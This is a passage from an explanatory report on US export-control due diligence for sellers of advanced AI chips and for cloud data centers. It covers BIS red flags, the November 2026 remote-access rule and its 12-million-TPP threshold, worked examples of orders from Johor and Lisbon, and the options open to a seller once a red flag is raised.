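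Flag 10 separates the two kinds of buyer better. An honest operator needs megawatts of power and matching cooling, and will usually have contracts for both by the time the servers arrive. A buyer planning to send the servers on to China needs only a place to receive them. A smuggler could rent an adequate data center as cover, but that would cost far more than a better website.

When a red flag matches nearly every new customer in an industry, sellers of AI chips usually need to inquire, and they can seldom rely on the guidance in Supplement No. 3 that they need not "go behind" what a buyer tells them.

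### The seven due-diligence actions

BIS goes further in the second half of the guidance, where it lists things a seller should do whether or not it has noticed anything odd. They are for new customers and for cloud providers, "especially" those outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. In abbreviated form, the seller should:

1. evaluate when the customer was incorporated;
2. trace its ownership, to see whether any party has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau;
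3. judge whether the end user's line of business fits the order;
4. tell the customer, before doing business, that the chips are subject to the EAR and need a license for the restricted country groups;
5. get an end-user certification that names all the parties and the intended use, and in which the customer promises not to divert the chips to military-intelligence or weapons uses;
6. get a written attestation from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers;
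7. evaluate whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, and if so look harder.

A seller can show that it completed the fourth, fifth and sixth actions because each produces a document. The notice in the fourth won't help the seller detect anything, but a customer that has received it can hardly claim later that it didn't know about the license requirement. The second and third require investigation, and BIS doesn't say how far up a chain of holding companies a seller must look. Only the seventh action includes a number.

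BIS's page of suggested information recommends asking a new customer for a copy of its business license, and asking every customer whether it will use the chips itself, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out computing power. If the chips are for resale, the seller should get the next buyer's name and address. Sellers should also check the answers for errors and mismatches, such as a phone number from a different country than the end user's. BIS warns that a customer's unwillingness to attest to something may be a red flag.

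Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) tells clients that BIS expects the seven actions "regardless of any red flags present", and that BIS could treat a failure to update internal policies as an aggravating factor in a later case. BIS's own wording is less firm. It first says the actions "can assist companies", then that companies "should take" them, and it says its suggested customer information is not meant to replace whatever a firm has already found works best. A cautious seller will follow Crowell & Moring's reading, because the paperwork costs little compared with an AI server, and because an enforcement official who finds diverted servers will want to know why the seller skipped a step BIS had publicly recommended.

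### An order from Johor

Suppose that in December 2026 the Texas server maker receives a second order. The buyer, a Malaysian company registered two years ago, plans to rent out computing power. It wants 400 eight-chip servers (3,200 chips) for a hall it leases on a data-center campus in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. The hall can supply eight megawatts to servers. The company has a short website, its registered office is a serviced suite in Kuala Lumpur, and its only shareholder is a holding company in Singapore.

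The seller can start with power, which takes only arithmetic to check. Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100 server and about 14.3 kilowatts for the newer DGX B200. Each server holds eight chips. BIS doesn't say whether its 10 megawatts covers only the servers or the whole site, including cooling, so the table shows both. The whole-site figures assume that cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent.

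| | H100 servers | B200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that 10 megawatts can run, counting servers only | about 7,800 | about 5,600 |
| Chips that 10 megawatts can run, with 30 percent added | about 6,000 | about 4,300 |
| Power for the 400-server order, counting servers only | 4.1 megawatts | 5.7 megawatts |
| Power for the 400-server order, with 30 percent added | 5.3 megawatts | 7.4 megawatts |

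BIS's threshold therefore works out to roughly 4,000 to 8,000 chips. The Johor order is below even the low end of that range, and the hall has enough power for the servers. If the hall could supply only two megawatts, the seller would have good reason to ask where the rest of the servers were going.

BIS tells sellers to evaluate the data center, but when a buyer leases one hall of several, it doesn't specify whether to count the hall or the whole campus. The campus may well exceed 10 megawatts even if the buyer's hall does not. Sellers who count the whole campus will give extra scrutiny to small tenants of large sites, while counting only the hall might miss a buyer that has rented three halls under three names. It is safer to ask the campus operator how much space the buyer and its affiliates lease in total.

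A threshold in megawatts also gets looser as chips improve. A 10-megawatt site with B200 servers has fewer chips than one with H100 servers, but about 60 percent more computing power by BIS's TPP measure. If BIS was worried about how large a model someone could train, it would have to lower the threshold with each generation of chips to keep the same standard.

A data center below the guidance's 10-megawatt threshold can still fall under a binding control. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access control of November 2026 applies when a data center provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or the other restricted places. By Nvidia's performance figures, about 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers provide that much, and they draw less than one megawatt. The Johor company would cross the binding threshold if it rented a quarter of its H100 servers to Chinese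 clients, or a little over a tenth if its servers were B200s, even though its data center would be well under 10 megawatts.

As for the flags, three apply before the seller has asked anything:

- Flag 1, because the company didn't exist in October 2022.
- Flag 5, because the seller can't yet tell who is behind the Singapore holding company. The installation address is known, so only the ownership half applies.
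- Flag 8, because the registered office is a serviced suite. The hall in Johor weakens it, since the company plainly has another site.

Flag 2 can't apply because the company has no earlier purchases, and flag 3 can't apply because nobody gave a home address. Flag 6 doesn't apply as long as the servers go straight to the hall. Checking flag 7 requires searching the restricted-party lists for both the Kuala Lumpur and the Singapore address. Whether flag 4 applies depends on how short a website has to be to raise it. Flags 10 and 11 remain open until the data center and the buyer reply.

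A seller that applies Flag 9 word for word will get the wrong answer for Malaysia. BIS defined the flag in May 2025 by country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which don't include Malaysia. It created the flag because those destinations require a license, and since November 19, 2026, Malaysia generally requires one too.

The seller should then ask for:

1. The company's Malaysian registration and business license, and the names of its directors.
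2. An ownership chart that continues past the Singapore company to the last parent, with the headquarters address of each company on it. A nominee shareholder at the top would leave flag 5 unresolved.
3. A signed end-user certification that names everyone who will buy, receive, install or operate the servers.
4. A letter from the campus operator that confirms the lease, the hall, and the power and cooling available on the delivery date. If the power arrives six months after the servers, the seller should ask where they will sit in the meantime.
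5. A statement of whether the company will rent the chips to customers headquartered in China or the other restricted places.

The second item is probably the most important. If the buyer's ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen, the sale needs a license wherever the data center is. An ordinary startup should be able to produce the ownership chart in a day, so a long delay would also be a warning sign.

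### Ownership after May 2025

BIS's later documents have made it harder for sellers to leave questions about a buyer's ownership unresolved. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on the license requirement that depends on where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023 and later moved it into the part of the rules that the AI licensing scheme rewrote. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, some sellers could reasonably have wondered whether the requirement still applied. In the 2026 guidance, BIS said the requirement had been in effect all along.

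Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* advises companies to review their recent sales if they read the pause as a broader relaxation. It also recommends that screening include a way to identify a customer's parent and headquarters before shipment. An unknown parent was one of eleven red flags in the May 2025 list, but under the 2026 guidance a seller can't tell whether it needs a license without knowing the parent, even if the customer gives good answers on power and web presence.

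Hogan Lovells reports that BIS is allowing data centers that might have received chips without the required license to keep using and servicing those chips until further notice.

The November 2026 rule then took much of the decision about the Johor order away from the seller. The seller now needs a license for Malaysia unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that this exemption is conditional on monthly reports, and Morrison Foerster says the exporter must file them. If the Singapore holding company belongs to an American investor with no foreign parent, the seller can ship without a license and file the reports. Otherwise the seller submits the ownership chart, the certification and the operator's letter with a license application, and BIS officials decide whether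 they are convincing. In October 2026 the seller would have had to decide that alone, unless it already knew of a Chinese parent or a barred use.

The seller still decides on the Lisbon order. Portugal is in Country Group A:1, where BIS puts less emphasis on the seven actions. Smugglers who read the rules will also have noticed this, and the new licensing requirement for Southeast Asia gives them a reason to try Europe.

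BIS's May 2025 list is apparently still its latest set of red flags written for chip sellers. But the November rule amends part 732 of the EAR, so a firm that screens buyers using a saved copy of Supplement No. 3 should replace it with the current text.

### What Nvidia has said about screening

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips. Four days after BIS published the guidance, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that Nvidia's flagship system weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack, and that customers know the rules and "monitor themselves very carefully".

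The argument about weight holds only for the largest systems. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms by Nvidia's specifications, so a forklift can move it on a pallet. Huang's remark about customers described buyers examining themselves, although BIS had just asked sellers to do it.

Huang repeated the claim in November 2025, according to a June 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren contrasted it with several prosecutions. In one, the Justice Department alleged exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In another, it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $510 million worth of servers to China. Warren asked whether the audit committee of Nvidia's board had evaluated the company's checks on its customers since the Super Micro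 indictment, and what records supported the statements that there was no evidence of diversion.

By December 2026 Huang's account had changed. He conceded at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that smugglers were getting machines with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) describes a global team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and identifies red flags. Nvidia had also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling. Huang gave no figures for the team's work, so outsiders can't judge how often a red flag stops a sale.

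Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. This does not rule out knowledge as BIS defines it, which requires only awareness of a high probability, not belief. Huang gave a similar answer about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, saying that he had not believed it was diverting them and that Nvidia would keep investigating. To apply BIS's standard to Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, an investigator would need to know which warning signs Nvidia's staff had seen before each sale and what they did to resolve them.

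## Screening a cloud customer

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced AI chips could rent access to them over the internet from a data center in, for example, Malaysia or Portugal. The data center could buy the chips lawfully, and the rental usually didn't violate the chip rules.

BIS created this opening in 2009. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS similarly held that a foreign customer could remotely use software on a US server without an export taking place, as long as the customer couldn't download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

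Red flags therefore had little relevance to cloud providers. A flag matters under the EAR because it can help show that a firm knew of a violation, but a provider that knew exactly which Chinese lab was using its machines usually did not know of any violation. BIS gave data centers little reason to ask who would log in, although it had told server sellers to ask where their machines would end up.

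### Guidance before the November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department first treated cloud customers as a hacking problem. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), proposed that every US cloud provider keep a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name, address and contact details;
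- the places and internet addresses from which it will use the service;
- its means of payment;
- its beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity from documents or by other means. It would need procedures for refusing an account, restricting one while checks continued, and closing one if the checks failed. It would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of its service ran their own programs.

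The proposal defines a red flag as a sign of "malicious cyber-enabled activities", so a Chinese company that gave its real name, paid its bills and trained a language model would not have raised a red flag.

Commerce has apparently never finalized this rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not yet enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. BIS's November 2026 rule amends other parts of the regulations. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025.

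That same month, BIS wrote a red flag for cloud providers themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the worldwide licensing scheme it later abandoned, added the flag to Supplement No. 3 as flag 28. It covered providers that help a customer train a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, fall under a new control entry, 4E091. That entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The flag applied if the customer had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and a short list of close partners, which did not include Portugal.

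Under the 2009 opinion, renting out chips was not an export, so Flag 28 addressed the export of the finished model weights instead. BIS warned that a provider could be aiding and abetting a violation if its customer sent the weights abroad without a required license. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, it had to apply for any required license or tell the customer to get one. Few red flags are this specific about what to ask and what to do with the answer, but this one applied to hardly anyone, because very few models had used enough computation to be covered by early 2025.

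In November 2026 BIS removed entry 4E091 and most of the licensing scheme, according to Morrison Foerster, and amended the part of the EAR that contains Supplement No. 3. Without that entry, no model can match flag 28 as BIS wrote it, so a provider can remove the flag from its checklist even if its copy of the supplement still includes it.

On May 13, 2025, BIS addressed cloud services in two other documents, one of which was its list of red flags for chip sellers. Under flag 11, a seller should be suspicious of a cloud provider that does not or cannot affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. But renting to users headquartered there was mostly lawful at the time. An honest provider with one small client headquartered in Shanghai couldn't affirm this, and the seller could not tell from the flag whether that client mattered.

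The other document was the policy statement on AI training. BIS described three situations in which training a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country could require a license:

1. A firm ships chips to a cloud provider that will use them for the training.
2. A provider that already has the chips abroad starts using them for it.
3. A US person supports the training in some other way.

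The third could apply to an American cloud company even if no chip crossed a border. In all three, though, the firm also had to know that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Providers rarely learn this because customers typically load their own software onto the rented machines.

By January 2026 BIS was asking about cloud users inside China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS had presumed that it would deny licenses to send these chips to China or Macau, but it now decides case by case if the exporter meets a set of conditions. Several of them concern remote users. The exporter must give BIS:

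- a description of how the Chinese buyer will keep military, intelligence and listed parties from using the chips remotely;
- a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela;
- if the buyer rents out computing power, confirmation that it and its cloud customers won't transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or give barred parties remote access to those models.

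Here the exporter collects the answers and BIS decides whether they are good enough. But the exporter has to get most of them from the Chinese buyer, and a list of intended users goes out of date when the buyer signs a new customer. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a Chinese company that trained a public chatbot on H200s would have to keep the Chinese military from using it.

BIS expected 100 more license applications a year under this policy and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total. That is 17 minutes per application, which seems far too little time to obtain and check a cloud company's customer list.

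### The license requirement for data centers

BIS's remote-access rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent outside China, which the January policy did not address.

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a firm needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. The rule controls chips based on how the data center will use them, and BIS did not redefine renting as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

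The data center can be anywhere, including Portugal. It can also be American-owned, because the exclusion for American-owned buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries does not extend to section 744.24. An American company's data center in Johor therefore needs a license if it serves enough Chinese customers.

Crossing the threshold leads to a case-by-case review of the application by BIS, not an automatic refusal. This is more lenient than BIS's January policy, which kept a presumption of denial for chips shipped to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. A Chinese company's Singapore branch may therefore find it easier to rent H200s than to import its own.

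The exporter's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale, and BIS's broad definition of knowledge applies. If the 200 eight-chip servers that the company near Lisbon wants for "AI services" are H100 servers, the company would cross the threshold by renting just under half of them to Chinese companies. If the Texas seller finds a Chinese-language page on which the buyer advertises the servers to labs in Shenzhen, the seller would struggle to argue later that it didn't know. A seller that asked who the expected customers were and received a plausible list with no Chinese companies is in a much better position, even if the buyer changes its plans in March.

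If a data center starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies after the chips are delivered, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original sale. BIS can regulate a cloud provider that never ships anything because such a change of use is an in-country transfer.

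The requirement still applies if a company builds American chips into a foreign server. The EAR normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up a small enough share of its value, but companies can't rely on that exemption when they know of the barred use.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It says these systems do not pose the same national security threat. But they can run on the same chips as other AI models, so a cluster used to recommend videos could also train a language model.

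Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough. BIS's procedures allow up to 90 days to resolve or escalate an application, so a provider that spends its first month identifying its Chinese customers may run out of time. Data centers that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like losing access to new chips than paying a fine.

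### How many chips it takes to reach 12 million TPP

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by eight gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives 759.5, so a data center crosses the threshold with its 760th H100. The table repeats the calculation for two newer Nvidia chips, using the company's performance figures.

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to cross the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
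|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| B300, in GB300 racks | 60,000 | about 200 | just under three 72-chip racks |

The B300 has such a high TPP because BIS uses the bit length that gives the highest result, and this chip is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits it is about as fast as the B200. A provider that upgrades from the B200 to the B300 therefore has to count many more TPP for a customer whose 8-bit training run runs at about the same speed.

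The threshold is low compared with the computing power behind the strongest models, but not compared with what some important Chinese models have needed. At typical efficiency, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS used in entry 4E091. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Because H800s calculate about as fast as H100s, a company with 760 H100s could do the same work in five months. If the threshold were ten times as high, a company could do it in about two weeks without its provider needing a license.

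A Chinese company could instead use several hundred chips to run a customer-service chatbot or simulate car crashes. Except for recommender systems, BIS counts computing power for commercial uses like these the same way as for training a frontier model, and considers the difference when it reviews a license application.

TPP also measures speed rather than total use. A customer that rents 760 H100s for a weekend reaches the same TPP as one that keeps them for three years, although the second can do more than 500 times as much computation. A provider should therefore watch each customer's peak number of chips as well as its monthly bill.

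### What the provider must find out

BIS now requires "robust due diligence," which includes a data center checking whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This check goes further than the license test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore company with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder may not count toward the threshold, but the provider must still look into the shareholder.

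The 2024 identification proposal would have given providers only some of this information. Its ownership check covers individuals who control the customer or own 25 percent of it, and its list of basic customer information does not include the ultimate parent company. A provider that based its sign-up form on the proposal would need to add a question about the parent.

Suppose BIS approves the shipment to the Johor company from the previous section, and by mid-2027 the company has rented out most of its 3,200 H100s to four customers.

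| Customer | H100s rented | Number that count toward the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company with an Australian parent | 1,200 | 0 |
| Singapore game studio with an ultimate parent in Shenzhen | 320 | 320 |
| Reseller in Tokyo | 500 | 260, which the reseller rents to a robotics company in Hangzhou |
| Hong Kong online shop, for product recommendations | 300 | 0, as long as it uses them only for that |

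The Johor company must count 580 chips, or about 9.2 million TPP, and does not need a license under section 744.24. But it can determine this only by checking each customer in a different way.

The Johor company has to trace the game studio's ownership. The studio's address and staff are in Singapore, and its bank account may be too, so none of these would reveal the parent in Shenzhen. The Johor company should ask for an ownership chart, as the server seller did when the Johor company was the buyer.

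The reseller is harder to screen, because BIS counts indirect access and the Johor company has no contract with the reseller's customers. The company could require the reseller to disclose its customers and report changes. It could also count all 500 of the reseller's chips, which is safer but would bring the total to 820 chips, or about 13 million TPP. The company would then need a license or have to take some chips back.

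The online shop's chips are left out of the total only because of how the shop uses them. If it began training a language model on them, the total would rise to 880 chips, or about 13.9 million TPP. The Johor company could therefore cross the threshold without signing a new customer or installing more chips. It can see how many chips the shop uses but may not be able to see what they are computing, so it will probably have to rely on a written promise from the shop and ask again from time to time.

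The example adds the Chinese customers' computing power together. BIS sometimes describes the computing power as going to "an entity" and sometimes to "companies", so a provider might argue that each customer has its own 12 million allowance. Adding the customers together is the safer reading.

The provider must also add up computing power across its sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold covers "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Large cloud companies commonly link their sites this way. A company with 20 linked sites would cross the threshold if it rented an average of 38 H100s per site to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. That would make the counting easier, but a provider might also split customers among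 unconnected sites to stay under the limit.

### Comparing the threshold with a red flag

Flag 11 and section 744.24 both largely concern whether a data center serves Chinese companies. Under flag 11, a seller that learns of one Chinese client has to decide how worried to be. Under section 744.24, a provider that rents 100 H100s to a Chinese biotech company and has no other Chinese customers can calculate that it is at 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold. It doesn't have to judge whether the client's website has too little information or its growth seems too fast.

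BIS also took over the decision about how much computing power is too much. Individual firms were badly placed to make it because they know little about what Chinese labs can do with a given number of chips. A numerical limit is also easier to automate than a red flag such as "little to no presence online." A provider's software could stop identified Chinese customers from renting more than 700 H100s in total until compliance staff have reviewed the account.

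The provider's remaining judgments are mostly about whether a customer is telling the truth, such as whether to believe an ownership chart, a reseller's customer list or a statement that the chips are used only to recommend products. A Chinese company that wants to hide will lie about these things, and if the provider believes it, the count will be too low. Red flags help here, since a nominee shareholder or a reseller that won't identify its clients is a reason to doubt the count.

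Chip sellers have an additional problem because they have to estimate how many chips a data center will rent out after delivery, while the data center can simply count the chips it rents out today, and a new provider may not have any customers yet.

A provider still has to screen customers below 12 million TPP, because the weapons and military-intelligence controls that BIS described in May 2025 have no minimum. Even 200 H100s, which fall below that threshold, could be very useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory.

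### The government's reasons and industry's objections

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". A firm already needed a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, but the company could get the same computing power by renting chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says it is bringing protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments. It worries that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation.

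The argument from consistency is persuasive, because it makes little sense to require a license for chips in a Chinese company's own data hall in Singapore but not for the same chips in a rented hall nearby. It doesn't settle where the threshold should be, though, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for industry comments. The firm also found BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects contestable, and many providers could point to BIS's own 2009 opinion, which had stood for almost 18 years.

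Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. BIS often issues chip controls this way, but this rule also followed a change of direction several months earlier. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

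Comments on the new rule are due by January 19, 2027. BIS will then have 29 days to change the threshold before existing providers' deadline to get a license.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is just as binding, but BIS lists its own staff as the contacts for questions, so a provider that asks what counts as a linked data center will be asking an agency that did not write the definition.

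Chinese companies also appear to have one option left, which is to rent chips that stay in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and renting out a chip in a Virginia data center involves none of these. A provider there could apparently rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a license under this section, unless another control applied. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify the customer's identity and find out who owned the company.

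## Resolving a red flag

Once a sale raises a red flag, the seller can no longer rely on the buyer's word alone. When the company in Lisbon explains why it declined installation, the Texas server maker has to check the explanation, not just record it, before shipping.

The seller may proceed if its inquiry has "explained or justified" the flag, but BIS doesn't define either word. A good test for any piece of evidence is how hard it would be for a smuggler to produce. The Lisbon buyer might say that it has its own engineers, but either an honest startup or a smuggler could say that, so the seller learns very little from the answer alone. The answer becomes useful if the buyer names the engineers, and the seller can confirm that they have installed such machines before and know which building these ones are going to.

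The evidence also has to address the specific red flag. A lease on a hall with plenty of power helps resolve doubts about the data center, but not about whether the buyer has a parent company in Shenzhen.

### Which evidence carries weight

BIS mentions six main kinds of evidence in its May 2025 guidance for chip sellers but doesn't rank them. The table puts the evidence that depends most on the customer first.

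| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user certification | The customer | What the customer promised, and who signed | A smuggler will sign it too |
| Ownership records | The customer and company registries | Who owns the customer on paper | Registries mostly hold what companies file, and a nominee can hide the real owner |
| Business license | A government office, usually by way of the customer | That the company exists | Doesn't show where the chips will go |
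| Data-center attestation | The data-center operator | That the customer may operate there and the site can run the servers | The operator wants the rent |
| Site visit | The seller's staff | That the building, racks and power are real | Covers one day, and the seller wants the sale |
| Independent audit | An outside auditor | The same, plus contracts and records | Costs more, and covers only what the auditor was hired to check |

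The ranking depends on how the seller gets the document. A registry extract that the seller downloads itself is better evidence than a PDF from the buyer. If the buyer owns the data center, the data-center attestation is only another statement by the buyer.

BIS recommends site visits as a best practice, or independent certified auditors as an alternative, to confirm what a data center has attested. A visit before delivery can show that a hall exists and has power, but only a later visit can show that the servers arrived and are still there. BIS itself conducted 1,786 of its 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025 after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A seller with a repeat customer could likewise check for the first batch of servers before shipping the second.

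Certifications and attestations arguably protect the seller more than they prevent diversion. Smugglers will sign whatever a sale requires, and the seller can later show an investigator that the buyer lied.

A customer who makes a false statement in a certification risks prosecution, because the EAR prohibit misrepresenting or concealing material facts in export control documents. BIS suggests that the certification include the signer's name, title and contact details, which should help prosecutors identify who lied. BIS investigations led to the convictions of 65 people and companies in fiscal year 2025, although the cases included firearms, drones and aircraft parts as well as more technical goods.

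This threat works best on people with something to lose. A data-center operator that has other tenants and always needs American chips would be foolish to sign a false letter for one customer. The director of a five-month-old shell company may be a nominee whom US prosecutors can't reach, and the company can disappear once the servers arrive. The operator's letter therefore deserves more weight than the buyer's certification, but neither should be enough to clear a serious flag without other evidence.

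### The four exits

After the inquiry, the seller can ship and keep a record of its reasons, refuse the order, apply for a license, or ask BIS for advice. To compare the costs, suppose the 200 Lisbon servers sell for $300,000 each. The order is then worth $60 million, and the seller would make $6 million at a 10 percent margin.

Shipping costs the seller the least at first, requiring some staff time and perhaps a flight to Lisbon. But the maximum civil penalty for a violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, so the seller could owe $120 million if the servers end up with a barred user. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum, as it says it did with its $252 million penalty for Applied Materials. A 5 percent chance of the maximum penalty would cancel out the seller's expected profit.

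A good record reduces the seller's risk but does not eliminate it. It can help show that the seller did not know of a diversion. But the license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent is part of the controls on the chips, so a seller that believed a forged ownership chart could still have violated them. The record would then mainly help the seller argue for a smaller penalty.

A seller that refuses the order gives up $6 million and possibly an honest customer, but it removes the risk from this shipment. Unlike a bank, which may have to report suspicious business it turns away, a server maker generally has no duty to report the inquiry, so the buyer can try a competitor that doesn't know about it.

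Under flag 22 in Supplement No. 3, a seller that doubts whether an earlier item had a required license must resolve those doubts before it services, upgrades or maintains that item. If a seller refuses an existing customer's new order because it suspects the customer diverted the last one, it must therefore also stop repairing the servers from that earlier order until it resolves those doubts.

Applying for a license leaves the judgment to the government, and the main drawback is delay. BIS has nine days for its first review, and other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to interagency committees. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question may not count toward that limit.

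| Applications covered | Period | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| All BIS applications | 2023 | 38 days on average |
| All BIS applications | 2024 | 60 days on average |
| All BIS applications | 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Chips for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | First half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| Technology exporters that don't list China as a primary market | Survey in early 2026 | 135 days (median) |
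| Technology exporters that do | Survey in early 2026 | 210 days (median) |

The 76-day figure comes from Semiconductor Industry Association data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The last two rows come from *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS received only 31 substantive answers, nearly all from large firms, and the 135-day median comes from only seven firms. It recruited respondents through trade associations that want faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Still, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 54 percent said they had lost business because of delays.

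BIS's average could also understate waits, because it covers only applications that BIS processed during the year. One that has been waiting for 18 months presumably doesn't count until BIS decides it. Some companies in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) had applications pending for one to two years. In a letter of July 29, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit. She blames the current leadership and compares 2025 with 2023, but by BIS's figures, nearly all of the increase in the average had happened by the end of 2024.

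If the Texas seller applied in early December 2026, it would get an answer by early February at BIS's average speed, or in mid-April at the 135-day median. These figures all predate the license requirements of November 2026, which will probably lengthen the queue.

BIS is unlikely to inspect the warehouse in Lisbon while the seller waits. It made 54 pre-license checks in fiscal year 2025, or roughly one for every 560 applications it processes in a year. Officials may have intelligence that the seller lacks, but in most cases they seem to work from documents, including the ones the seller collected.

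Asking BIS is quicker if someone answers. BIS invites firms to contact its local enforcement offices, and its Office of Exporter Services answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal year 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. But firms complain that they can't get useful answers. Only 8 percent of those in the CSIS survey called BIS "very responsive", and several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) says the agency has curtailed communication between its staff and industry. BIS's figures and these complaints could both be accurate, since slow licensing would produce more calls.

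A phone call also leaves the seller with little to show an investigator. For a written record, the seller needs an advisory opinion, which is BIS's answer to a question about how the rules apply. Under its rules, BIS has 30 days to respond. Opinions work best for questions about a product or a facility, such as the connected chip plants in Supplement No. 3. BIS is less likely to be able to tell whether a particular buyer is lying.

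BIS can also change its position, as it did on cloud computing in November, so a firm should check that an opinion still holds before relying on it for a new sale.

### A buyer that won't name its parent

Suppose the Texas seller looks up the Lisbon company in the Portuguese registry and finds that its only shareholder is a holding company in Cyprus. When the seller asks who owns the holding company, the purchasing manager replies that the investors prefer to stay private.

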